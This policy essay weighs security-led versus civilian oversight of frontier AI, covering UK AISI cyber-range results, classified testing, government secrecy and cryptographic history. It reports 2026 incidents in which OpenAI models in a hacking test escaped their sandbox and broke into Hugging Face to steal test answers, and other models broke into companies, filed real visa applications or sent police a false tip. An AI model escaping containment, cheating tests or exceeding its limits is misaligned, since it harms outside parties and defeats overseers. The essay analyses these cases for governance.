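UK AISI's simulation "The Last Ones" is a company network of about 20 machines with deliberate weaknesses. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to complete 32 steps to take over all of it, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

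The institute also published the test's limits. The network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence of whether it could attack industrial machinery.

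In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the simulation "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and another, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be luck. The success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of improvement, since no model had finished it before.

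The institute used the same network in July to test open-weight models. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months earlier. A full attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the Claude model. Based on these and other cyber tests, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open models four to seven months behind the closed ones. This gap helps a government judge how much time it would gain by restricting a closed model, and the institute estimated it without using intelligence reports.

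### What the NSA's secrets could add

UK AISI's shorter tests are becoming too easy for frontier models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a fairly low limit on computing. Without that limit, the success rates were too high for the institute to calculate how long a task the models could handle. UK AISI said in May that it was developing harder tests, including some with active defenses.

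The NSA could supply harder questions because it knows of unpublished flaws in real software. A model can't have memorized these from its training data, so it would have to discover them itself. But using such a flaw in a test could expose it, especially if the model runs on the developer's computers. The WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, used a leaked NSA tool that exploited a flaw the agency had long kept secret.

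Civilian testers have reasonable substitutes for classified software flaws. They can plant new flaws or use ones that researchers found after the model's training ended. These should be good enough to measure how skilled a model is, but they can't show whether it would find the particular flaws that foreign hackers, or the NSA itself, are using now.

American intelligence agencies have used Mythos in at least one classified exercise, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for securing important software. An unnamed official said in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) that the model identified vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours, but that this doesn't mean it could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had gone further at a public hearing, saying the tool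 "broke into almost all of our classified systems". He attributed the claim to the NSA Director, Joshua Rudd. The NSA declined to comment.

The public can't tell whether the agencies saw the model find a weakness or break in, which are very different results. The government has good reason to conceal which systems had which vulnerabilities, but less reason to conceal whether the model broke in, particularly after a senator said publicly that it did.

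Outsiders could debate the public tests in more detail. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), skeptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This matters for the threshold because restricting one model does little good if another with the same abilities is on sale.

### Access does not require leadership

Even if judging a model requires classified information held by another agency, a civilian lead overseer can make the judgement as long as it has access to that information. Civilian staff can get security clearances, though the process is slow and expensive, and CAISI's agreements with developers already support classified testing.

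Access can also take several forms. For the nuclear classifier, Anthropic needed only a list that the NNSA had prepared for sharing. To judge whether a model would help a particular foreign group, a civilian overseer might need a classified summary of what the group lacks, but not the name of the informant who reported it. Software may eventually make some sharing unnecessary. In March, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Such methods could in principle let an agency run secret questions on a company's model without revealing the questions to the company or the model's weights to the agency.

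Supporters of security leadership can fairly reply that a civilian overseer may not know what to ask for. The NSA could withhold information when disclosure would conflict with its interests, such as details of a software flaw it wants to keep using. Interpreting intelligence also takes experience, and an official who reads one alarming report may not know how often its source has been wrong.

These difficulties are real, and they are a reason to have intelligence analysts assess the reliability of their evidence and to let the overseer question them, but not to give the analysts' agency the final word. Developers know more than anyone about their own models, yet few people conclude that developers should have the final say on whether those models are safe. The argument for NSA leadership is stronger when the source is so sensitive that the agency won't describe its evidence even to cleared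 civilians. It would help to know how often this happens.

### Comparing open and classified assessments

The government could test how much classified knowledge matters by having people assess the same models with and without it. It would have to separate the effect of that knowledge from differences between the people. In 1976 the CIA gave a group of outside experts, known as Team B, the same kind of secret evidence about the Soviet Union that its own analysts used. The group reached much more alarming conclusions, many of which later turned out to be exaggerated. If CAISI and the NSA disagreed about an AI model, the cause could likewise be differences in their staff rather than in the intelligence they had.

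In a better design, a team of cleared testers would first assess a model using only public knowledge and their own unclassified tests, and write down whether it crossed the threshold. They would then see the relevant intelligence, run any classified tests and decide again. A second team without clearances would assess the same model with the same amount of time and computing. A referee from outside both agencies would record which verdicts changed, which part of the test was responsible, and whether a civilian overseer could have been given a summary of the secret. The government could publish the number of changed verdicts without revealing the secrets behind them.

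President Biden's 2024 memorandum, since rescinded, could have produced some of this evidence, because it sent the findings of classified and unclassified tests to the same institute. No government appears to have published a comparison of such findings. UK AISI and American intelligence agencies both tried Mythos Preview, but UK AISI used a simulated network and the agencies used real systems, so a difference in their results wouldn't show what classified knowledge added.

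The comparison would need to cover nuclear, biological and cyber risks separately, and include enough models that some were close calls. If the intelligence rarely changed a verdict, the government could rely mostly on open testing. If it often changed the verdict and cleared civilians could use it, those civilians would need guaranteed access. The NSA would have a much better claim to decide for itself if the intelligence often changed the verdict but the agency could not share it in time or in a usable form.

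## Whether security-led oversight would neglect misalignment and harms at home

One objection to security leadership is that an agency focused on finding attackers would be slow to study harmful behavior that no attacker caused, and might never study what AI does to workers, children and consumers. The NSA's secrets are useful for judging what a hostile group could do with a model, but nobody hostile was involved in several of the worst AI incidents of 2026. In July, for example, OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them.

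### How the neglect would happen

Testers at an agency trained to look for hostile actors start by asking what an attacker wants to do, what is stopping him and how much the model would help. They may remove the model's safeguards and order it to attack something, because a spy who stole the model could do the same.

Testers looking for misalignment check whether a model does something forbidden without being prompted. If it does, they need to find out why, which can mean going back through months of training. An agency could run excellent tests of hacking ability for years without anyone there having a reason to investigate a model's behavior in this way.

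Most harms at home have even less to do with attackers. A chatbot can deepen a teenager's depression, or an employer's software can turn down good applicants, while the customer is using the product as sold.

The American mandates mostly fit this description. The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking ability. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. That directive would be hard to apply if an AI broke into a computer without anyone ordering it to, because the main federal hacking law generally requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally.

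The Justice Department announced its own AI task force in November. Its founding memorandum, as the National Law Review describes it, concerns misuse by foreign states, international criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. Since Justice is mainly a law-enforcement department, intelligence agencies aren't the only ones preoccupied with misuse. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September has a similar emphasis. It is aimed at major risks like cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The signers promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, according to a Czech report, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*

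An agency can do more than its mandate requires, however, so its response to actual incidents is better evidence.

### The incidents of 2026 and who found them

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. OpenAI (2026) says it had made the models less likely to refuse and left off the filters it uses in its products. The models could install software through an internal server but had no direct access to the internet. They found a flaw in that server that its maker didn't know about, used it to get out, and moved across OpenAI's research network to a machine with an internet connection. They then guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions to the test and broke in to get them, using stolen credentials and other unknown flaws.

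The models therefore misbehaved during a capability test, the kind the June order calls for. If nobody had noticed the theft, it might have raised their scores. A tester interested only in the scores would have correctly concluded that the models were very good at hacking, but missed that they had attacked a real company to cheat.

Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. The company brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally. But Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. Both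 accounts could be true if OpenAI's staff found the activity themselves, but after the FBI had been notified.

OpenAI then asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the models' behavior. The groups published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI's report traced the behavior to May, before the period the groups were asked to examine, and concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

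The table shows how this and other cases came to light. It draws on the accounts above, UK AISI's disclosures about its own test, Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*, and Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

| What the models did | How it came to light | Who published an account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | Hugging Face, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research |
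| Anthropic models broke into three organizations, starting in April | Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs | Anthropic |
| A Meta model broke into another company | Meta disclosed it and blamed an error by Irregular, the company running the test | Meta |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications | Anthropic found them and told the government | Anthropic |
| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July | Anthropic detected it in late September | Anthropic and the police |
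| AI agents acted against real people and organizations during a UK AISI test | UK AISI disclosed it | UK AISI |

OpenAI's agents also opened non-public files on an Australian government health-statistics portal and went beyond their instructions on US government websites.

In these accounts, no American agency, including the NSA and CAISI, is credited with discovering a case. An agency's mission may therefore matter less than its access to developers' records. Neither the NSA nor CAISI could have found 20 visa applications in a company's test logs without seeing the logs, and the company itself took weeks or months to find them.

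### What the agencies did next

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took the first steps of its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to The Indian Express. On 30 September a senior official told Reuters that the inquiry covered the whole industry and that the FTC would demand information from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the subpoenas seek documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

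The FTC can compel documents and testimony, which CAISI cannot. But to call a practice unfair, it normally has to show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A leak of users' personal data might qualify. The visa applications mainly wasted the State Department's time, so they would be a poor basis for an unfairness case. Deception might be easier to prove if a company had told customers that it controlled its models better than it did.

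The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, says he avoids "anthropomorphizing" AI. He has argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" This is a sensible way to assign legal responsibility because it stops companies from blaming their software. But it could mislead as a guide to what went wrong, because nobody told OpenAI's models to enter Hugging Face. A consumer agency could also overlook misalignment if it looked only for a careless company.

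The security side responded quickly when Anthropic reported the visa applications and the false police tip in October. The Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, told AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately and repair the damage. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan. Clayton later said, "If your product does that, you are responsible," and the force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The warning specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*.

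Later that month the NSA, NIST and CISA jointly published voluntary guidance on AI agents that get out of control during training and testing. They defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes those caused mainly by an outsider tricking the agent.

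Hoefer considers the visa applications a good example. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. In such a case, the three agencies want the developer to preserve the evidence, find the root cause and strengthen its controls before restarting the system. They also set up channels for reporting near misses.

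This guidance is good evidence that the NSA can help oversee misalignment, since the guidance covers what agents do without instructions. It's weaker evidence about what the NSA would do as lead overseer, because NIST co-wrote it. It also came more than four months after the order that set up the cyber benchmark, and after most of the incidents in the table.

### Are rogue agents just another security problem?

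Supporters of security leadership can argue that an AI agent breaking into a network is a security matter, whatever the cause. For the network's defenders, this is almost entirely right. Hugging Face had to close the holes and replace the stolen credentials just as it would have after a human attack, and an agency that fights hackers every day could help with that.

It's less true of prevention. If the attacker is a criminal, the government can prosecute him or disrupt his servers. If a model attacks because of something it learned in training, fixing the security flaw it used doesn't remove the tendency to attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". An agency has to understand that kind of failure to judge whether the company has fixed it.

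Security agencies also have long experience with insider threats, meaning trusted people who abuse their access. They can limit the damage without knowing anyone's motives by giving each person only the access the job requires, recording what everyone does and requiring a second person's approval for dangerous actions. These measures should work on AI agents too, though Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 showed that the NSA didn't always apply them to its own contractors.

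Comparing AI agents to human insiders is less helpful for finding out why an agent broke the rules. Investigators of a human insider look for debts, grudges or a foreign recruiter. An AI agent may break rules because its training rewarded it for solving problems by any available means, and every copy of the model may have the same tendency. The NSA has no obvious advantage over AI companies or UK AISI in studying how training produces such tendencies.

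UK AISI kept its alignment research after its renaming, even while an official from GCHQ was its interim director. Having "security" in an agency's name or a director from an intelligence agency therefore does not necessarily displace this research. However, the institute is a civilian body, and the minister who renamed it expressly kept misalignment in its remit. The June order gives the NSA no such instruction.

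The President could add misalignment to the NSA's mandate by extending the benchmark to what models do unprompted. The NSA would have its own reasons to test for this. A model that ignores limits could endanger the agency's networks, since it uses frontier models itself, and a model that cheats could make its benchmark results worthless. The danger of neglect is real under the present mandate, but a short amendment could remove much of it.

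### Do appeals to national security weaken the rules?

Two academic papers make a broader argument about security framing, or describing AI mainly as a matter of national security. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) focuses on risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which someone must act. It draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

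Starr distinguished two methods of counting harm. One adds up the total harm to society, so disabling one person for a year is as bad as disabling 365 people for a day each. The other treats the year-long disability as worse because one person bears all of it. Starr thought that military organizations and autocracies relied too heavily on the first method, while democracies used both. Khlaaf and West argue that talk of an AI arms race with China is pushing the United States toward that first method and toward military AI that is less safe than older defense systems.

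The paper mainly criticizes AI companies and safety organizations, not the NSA. It argues that military AI should meet established safety-engineering standards, including the Defense Department's own, so it doesn't show that a security agency would tolerate more risk than Commerce. In June, the national-security case against Anthropic's model led to a stricter decision than the company thought the jailbreak deserved. Starr's distinction still matters for harms at home, because an overseer that looks mainly for national catastrophes could easily miss a product that severely harms a few children.

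Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments and companies use the race with China to defeat regulation, claiming that each month of extra speed adds more to a country's security than any reduction in risk. He replies that leads in AI don't last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. He also argues that good rules often help innovation, and that deregulation weakens security by making cyberattacks and biological weapons easier.

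UK AISI's finding that open models trail closed ones by only months on cyber tasks supports Abiri's point about short leads. But a few months can be valuable if hospitals and banks use them to repair their systems. Abiri's broader claim about innovation is harder to apply to AI because much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules.

Some evidence supports his account of the politics. In the June order, Trump attributes American leadership in AI partly to his refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". The Justice Department's task force is also to advise on proposals that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". But worries about security also led to the export controls on Anthropic's models and to the Gottheimer–Lawler bill for mandatory NSA reviews. Fear of losing a race seems to weaken rules, though fear of a particular attack can strengthen them. Security agencies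 have reason for both fears, so putting one in charge wouldn't reliably make the rules weaker or stronger.

### Who would look after workers, children and consumers?

The replies about rogue agents don't help much with harms at home. Nobody would expect an insider-threat program to notice a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice, because the chatbot hasn't broken into anything. The government could treat such harms as national-security threats, but that would apply exceptional powers to ordinary problems.

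Car safety shows how an agency might test for harms without having to imagine an attacker. According to the Associated Press, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, analyzes the results, publishes them and sets national standards. An AI equivalent might measure how a chatbot responds in many simulated conversations with a distressed child.

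Supporters of security leadership can reply more convincingly here that other agencies can do this work. The NSA could judge hacking ability while the FTC protected consumers and the Labor Department dealt with jobs. The FTC's inquiry went ahead after the June order, which suggests that security leadership doesn't have to stop consumer protection. States can act too. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law, according to Engadget.

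This division still leaves gaps. The FTC and the states mostly act after a product is on sale, and consumer law does little for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Trump and people close to him have also cited the FTC and the Justice Department as a reason not to write new rules, according to The Indian Express. Ferguson represents consumers on the Super Intelligence Force, which he helps lead. But the force is also supposed to keep American AI ahead, so he has been asked to help the companies he is investigating.

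Giving CAISI the lead wouldn't by itself fill these gaps. The House bill on CAISI gives it mostly security work, so it too could spend nearly all its time on hackers and weapons. For harms at home, the important choice is between a narrow mandate and a broad one. A broad mandate suits a civilian agency better, but the agency would still need the instructions and the staff.

### What evidence would settle it

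The best test of whether security-led oversight would neglect misalignment is how the government handles the next serious incident. METR has proposed that independent investigators identify the models, conditions and safeguards involved and follow the agents' reasoning as the incident developed, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They would ask whether the agents deceived people, worked together or would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also look for training runs that reinforced the behavior and check whether the developer's remedy dealt with the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

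The charge of neglect would be much weaker if the NSA or the Super Intelligence Force obtained such an investigation and acted on its findings, but it would look right if they asked only how the agent got out and which flaw it used. A model that scored below the cyber threshold but kept leaving its test environment would also test the charge. The June order gives the NSA Director no clear basis for labeling that model a covered frontier model, so if the government reviewed it anyway, that would be evidence against the charge.

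A single incident would be much weaker evidence about harms at home, because the damage is spread over many people and often builds up slowly. It would be more useful to know which agencies test frontier models for effects on children, consumers and workers, how many people they employ to do it, and whether that work shrinks when a security agency takes the lead. The outcome of the FTC's inquiry will also help. An order requiring better testing before release would show that consumer law can do some of what a broader overseer would do, while a fine after the fact would leave that work undone.

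## What secrecy does to the scientific checking of safety claims

People outside the government can't tell whether an overseer is neglecting or misjudging a danger unless they can see some of its work. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. By August, the Trump administration had finished the rules for its new testing program but kept them secret.

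### The publication halt

CAISI's reports had included many details that readers could check. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American models on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

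The results of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation suited the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates". But readers could see where the evidence was thin. For example, the claim that DeepSeek's models cost more to use came from a comparison with one American model, which was 35% cheaper on average for similar performance. Skeptics could also try the jailbreak themselves, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. They couldn't repeat every test, since CAISI had built some of the benchmarks privately with universities and other agencies.

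CAISI kept most of its other work private even then. As of May 2026, American officials had not specified which models its 40 or so evaluations covered, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. The halt therefore probably deprived the public of more information about Chinese models than about unreleased American ones. It also seemed to conflict with Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, which directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models.

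CAISI kept testing models internally, according to the Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. The publication halt was supposed to be temporary, but in November, three months after the June order's main deadline, the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. The known exception is CAISI and UK AISI's July assessment of Kimi K3, which found that the Chinese model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development", as quoted in a letter to Lutnick from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China.

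Members of both parties asked about the halt. In June, Budd asked Cairncross and Kratsios for CAISI to be allowed to publish its research, according to the Office of Senator Budd. Khanna's letter of 13 August asked more narrowly why CAISI no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (2026). The DeepSeek report had included such results, finding that the Chinese models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

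### The unpublished framework

The June order classifies the cyber benchmark and its threshold but not the voluntary framework for early access to models, as Axios pointed out in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In early August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but wouldn't describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). White House staff went through the framework with selected companies on 4 August. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish it "baffling" (Fortune, 2026).

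Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites them as saying that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but defines neither term clearly. The government would keep the models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. Officials from several offices would review each model. If that is right, the framework spreads the review more widely than the order suggests.

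As of 10 September, the White House had not released the framework or given a date for doing so, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive". Under these rules, a company can publicise only the reviews that went well.

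The White House's critics asked for only partial disclosure. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified explanation, within 30 days of 3 August, of how the government restricts access to models, with a classified annex if necessary. In a letter of 9 September published by ARI (2026), 28 groups, including the progressive Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operating details, but accepted that some parts of it might have to stay secret. They also argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

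A White House spokesperson replied that material being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued the administration on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

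Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the first release under the lawsuit was 132 pages long and almost entirely blacked out. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them: the seven-page framework, dated 31 July; a seven-page draft executive order from May; and 28 messages to AI companies, totaling 46 pages, discussing which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

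The government claimed three exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act for the framework. The first covers properly classified information, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's remark. The second protects the President's communications and advice given before a decision. The third rests on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which mainly protects information about cyber threats that companies share, so it isn't obvious how rules the government wrote for itself qualify. The documents that Bot Mutiny reviewed show no court ruling on these claims.

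### What outsiders can't do without the results

Publishing a test lets a second team repeat it. If that team gets a different result, the cause may be luck or a detail that nobody thought important, such as how long the model could keep trying. Researchers can't identify the cause if they see only the verdict.

It also lets people find errors in the scoring. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies tests of AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Testers who check only whether the flight was booked may count the run as a success even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way. Finding that mistake requires a record of every step. The same is true of hacking tests, as UK AISI showed when it disclosed that a badly configured router had helped two models in its simulated network.

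Comparing models requires results from the same test under the same conditions. A hospital choosing between two models might want to know which is easier to trick into following malicious instructions. CAISI's DeepSeek report made this kind of comparison and found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely to follow instructions planted by attackers than agents built on the American models. A label based on classified results wouldn't help the hospital choose, because two models with the same label may differ greatly.

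The fourth loss is the chance to learn from other people's failures. In October 2024, researchers at a security conference in Virginia spent two days attacking several AI systems in an exercise led by NIST. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, such as producing false information or exposing private data. They also found weaknesses in NIST's guidance for companies on testing AI. NIST finished a report near the end of the Biden administration but never published it, according to MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025), which attributes the decision to possible conflicts with the new administration's policies. Companies therefore kept using the guidance without the exercise's findings. No intelligence agency was responsible, and nothing in the account suggests that the findings were classified.

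### Three successes in ten attempts

UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. From these two numbers, a reader can estimate that the model succeeds 30% of the time, and can also tell that the estimate is imprecise, because a model with a rather different true success rate could easily have produced the same result in so few attempts.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the evidence reasonably well. One standard method, the Wilson interval, keeps every rate *p* for which the observed 0.3 lies within 1.96 standard errors:

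|0.3 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10)

Solving this gives a range of about 11% to 60%. A more cautious method gives 7% to 65%. The model might therefore succeed in about one in nine attempts, or in more than half. If the institute had seen 30 successes in 100 attempts, the Wilson range would have been 22% to 40%.

Three successes are enough to show that the model can take over this network, and some decisions require no more than that. They are weak evidence of how often it would do so, or of whether it is better than a rival that succeeded twice. The interval also accounts only for chance, and is valid only if the attempts were independent. It doesn't measure performance on real networks, so the institute's admission that its network had no active defenders matters as much as the score.

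Failures are even easier to misread. By the same method, a model that failed all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 28%. An official who reported only that the model "did not pass" would make it sound much safer than the evidence supports.

Suppose a secret rule labels a model dangerous if it succeeds in at least 5 of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% would get the label about 15% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 60% would not get it about 17% of the time. A company or customer who saw only the label couldn't tell whether it was one of these mistakes. The NSA may run thousands of attempts and have far better evidence than UK AISI, but outsiders couldn't tell that from a yes-or-no answer.

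### What secrecy protects

Evaluators have good reasons to keep parts of a test secret. Published questions can end up in a model's training data even by accident, because developers collect that data from the public internet. A developer that wanted to avoid a "covered" label could also train its model to do badly on the known questions.

Publishing everything would also help attackers, as Hickok concedes. A criminal might learn from a detailed report which model is best at breaking into a particular kind of system, or which jailbreak still works. Even the names of the trusted partners are sensitive. The government says it derived them from confidential customer lists, and a list of companies with early access to a powerful hacking model would also interest anyone who wanted to steal the model.

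Semafor's opinion piece *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends secrecy on different grounds. It argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the government isn't hiding a working safety test. In its account, the program mainly gives the government a head start on what is coming, which may be valuable for attack and defense and is therefore worth keeping private. This is plausible, but it makes secrecy a reason to treat the NSA's label as a tool of national advantage, which gives hospitals and banks less reason to rely on the label as a safety finding.

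None of these reasons applies well to the general rules. A company can't train its model on a description of who reviews the model, how long the reviewers have and how the company can object. Even the number of attempts and successes usually reveals little about the questions.

### Two ciphers and two secrets

Cryptographers have argued about secrecy for much longer than AI researchers have. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, proposed that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. AI testers can follow a similar rule by publishing a test's method and keeping its questions secret. Two American standards show what can happen when an agency also hides its reasons.

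IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the 1970s for banks and civilian agencies. The NSA reviewed it, and the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, adopted it in 1977. The final cipher had a shorter key than IBM's earlier designs and new S-boxes, the tables that scramble the data. Neither the NSA nor IBM fully explained the tables, and some outside experts suspected a hidden weakness.

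They were wrong about the tables. In 1990 two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, described differential cryptanalysis, which attacks ciphers by tracking how small differences between messages affect the encrypted versions. DES resisted the attack unusually well, and most random changes to the tables would have made the cipher much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed that his team had known about the attack in 1974 and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. Accounts differ on how much of the improvement was the NSA's work, but its secret knowledge evidently helped strengthen the cipher.

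Critics were right that the key was too short. It had 56 bits, which allows about 72 quadrillion possible keys. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two American cryptographers, estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built one for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency had wanted an even shorter key, of 48 bits. Outsiders could see the problem from the start because the key's length was public and they could use it to calculate how long a search would take.

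Dual EC was one of four methods for generating random numbers in a standard that NIST issued in 2006 with the NSA's help. Encryption software uses random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. Dual EC relied on two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and the standard didn't explain how they were chosen.

In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number *d* that links them, so that P = *d*Q. Multiplying by *d* turns the generator's visible output into its next hidden state, so about 32 bytes of output would be enough for someone who knew *d* to predict everything that followed. They didn't claim that the NSA had kept such a number.

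NIST left Dual EC in the standard for six more years after the 2007 finding. In September 2013 newspapers, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had deliberately put a weakness in the method. NIST told people that month to stop using it and removed it from its guidance in 2014. A former NSA research director later called it regrettable that the NSA had continued to support Dual EC after the 2007 finding.

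With both DES and Dual EC, outsiders saw unexplained numbers in a public standard and knew that the NSA had been involved. The secret in DES was a defense, while the one in Dual EC was almost certainly a back door. Nobody could have told which was which from the NSA's general competence or trustworthiness. Shumow and Ferguson found the problem in Dual EC because NIST had published the method, including the points. Outside researchers have less to examine with a classified AI benchmark than they had with either standard.

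The comparison with AI is limited because an agency that breaks codes has an obvious motive to weaken a cipher, while the NSA's motives for misjudging an AI model are less clear. The history alone doesn't favor civilian agencies, because the civilian agency issued both standards and was slow to act on a public warning. An outside committee concluded in 2014 that NIST should still seek the NSA's advice on cryptography, but needed enough expertise of its own to reject it.

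NIST had already tried a better procedure when it replaced DES. From 1997 it held an open competition in which cryptographers around the world attacked 15 candidate ciphers, and the NSA also reviewed the finalists. Two Belgians designed the winner. AI testers can't copy this completely, because an AI test, unlike a cipher, may stop being useful once everyone has studied it.

### Delayed release, summaries and cleared reviewers

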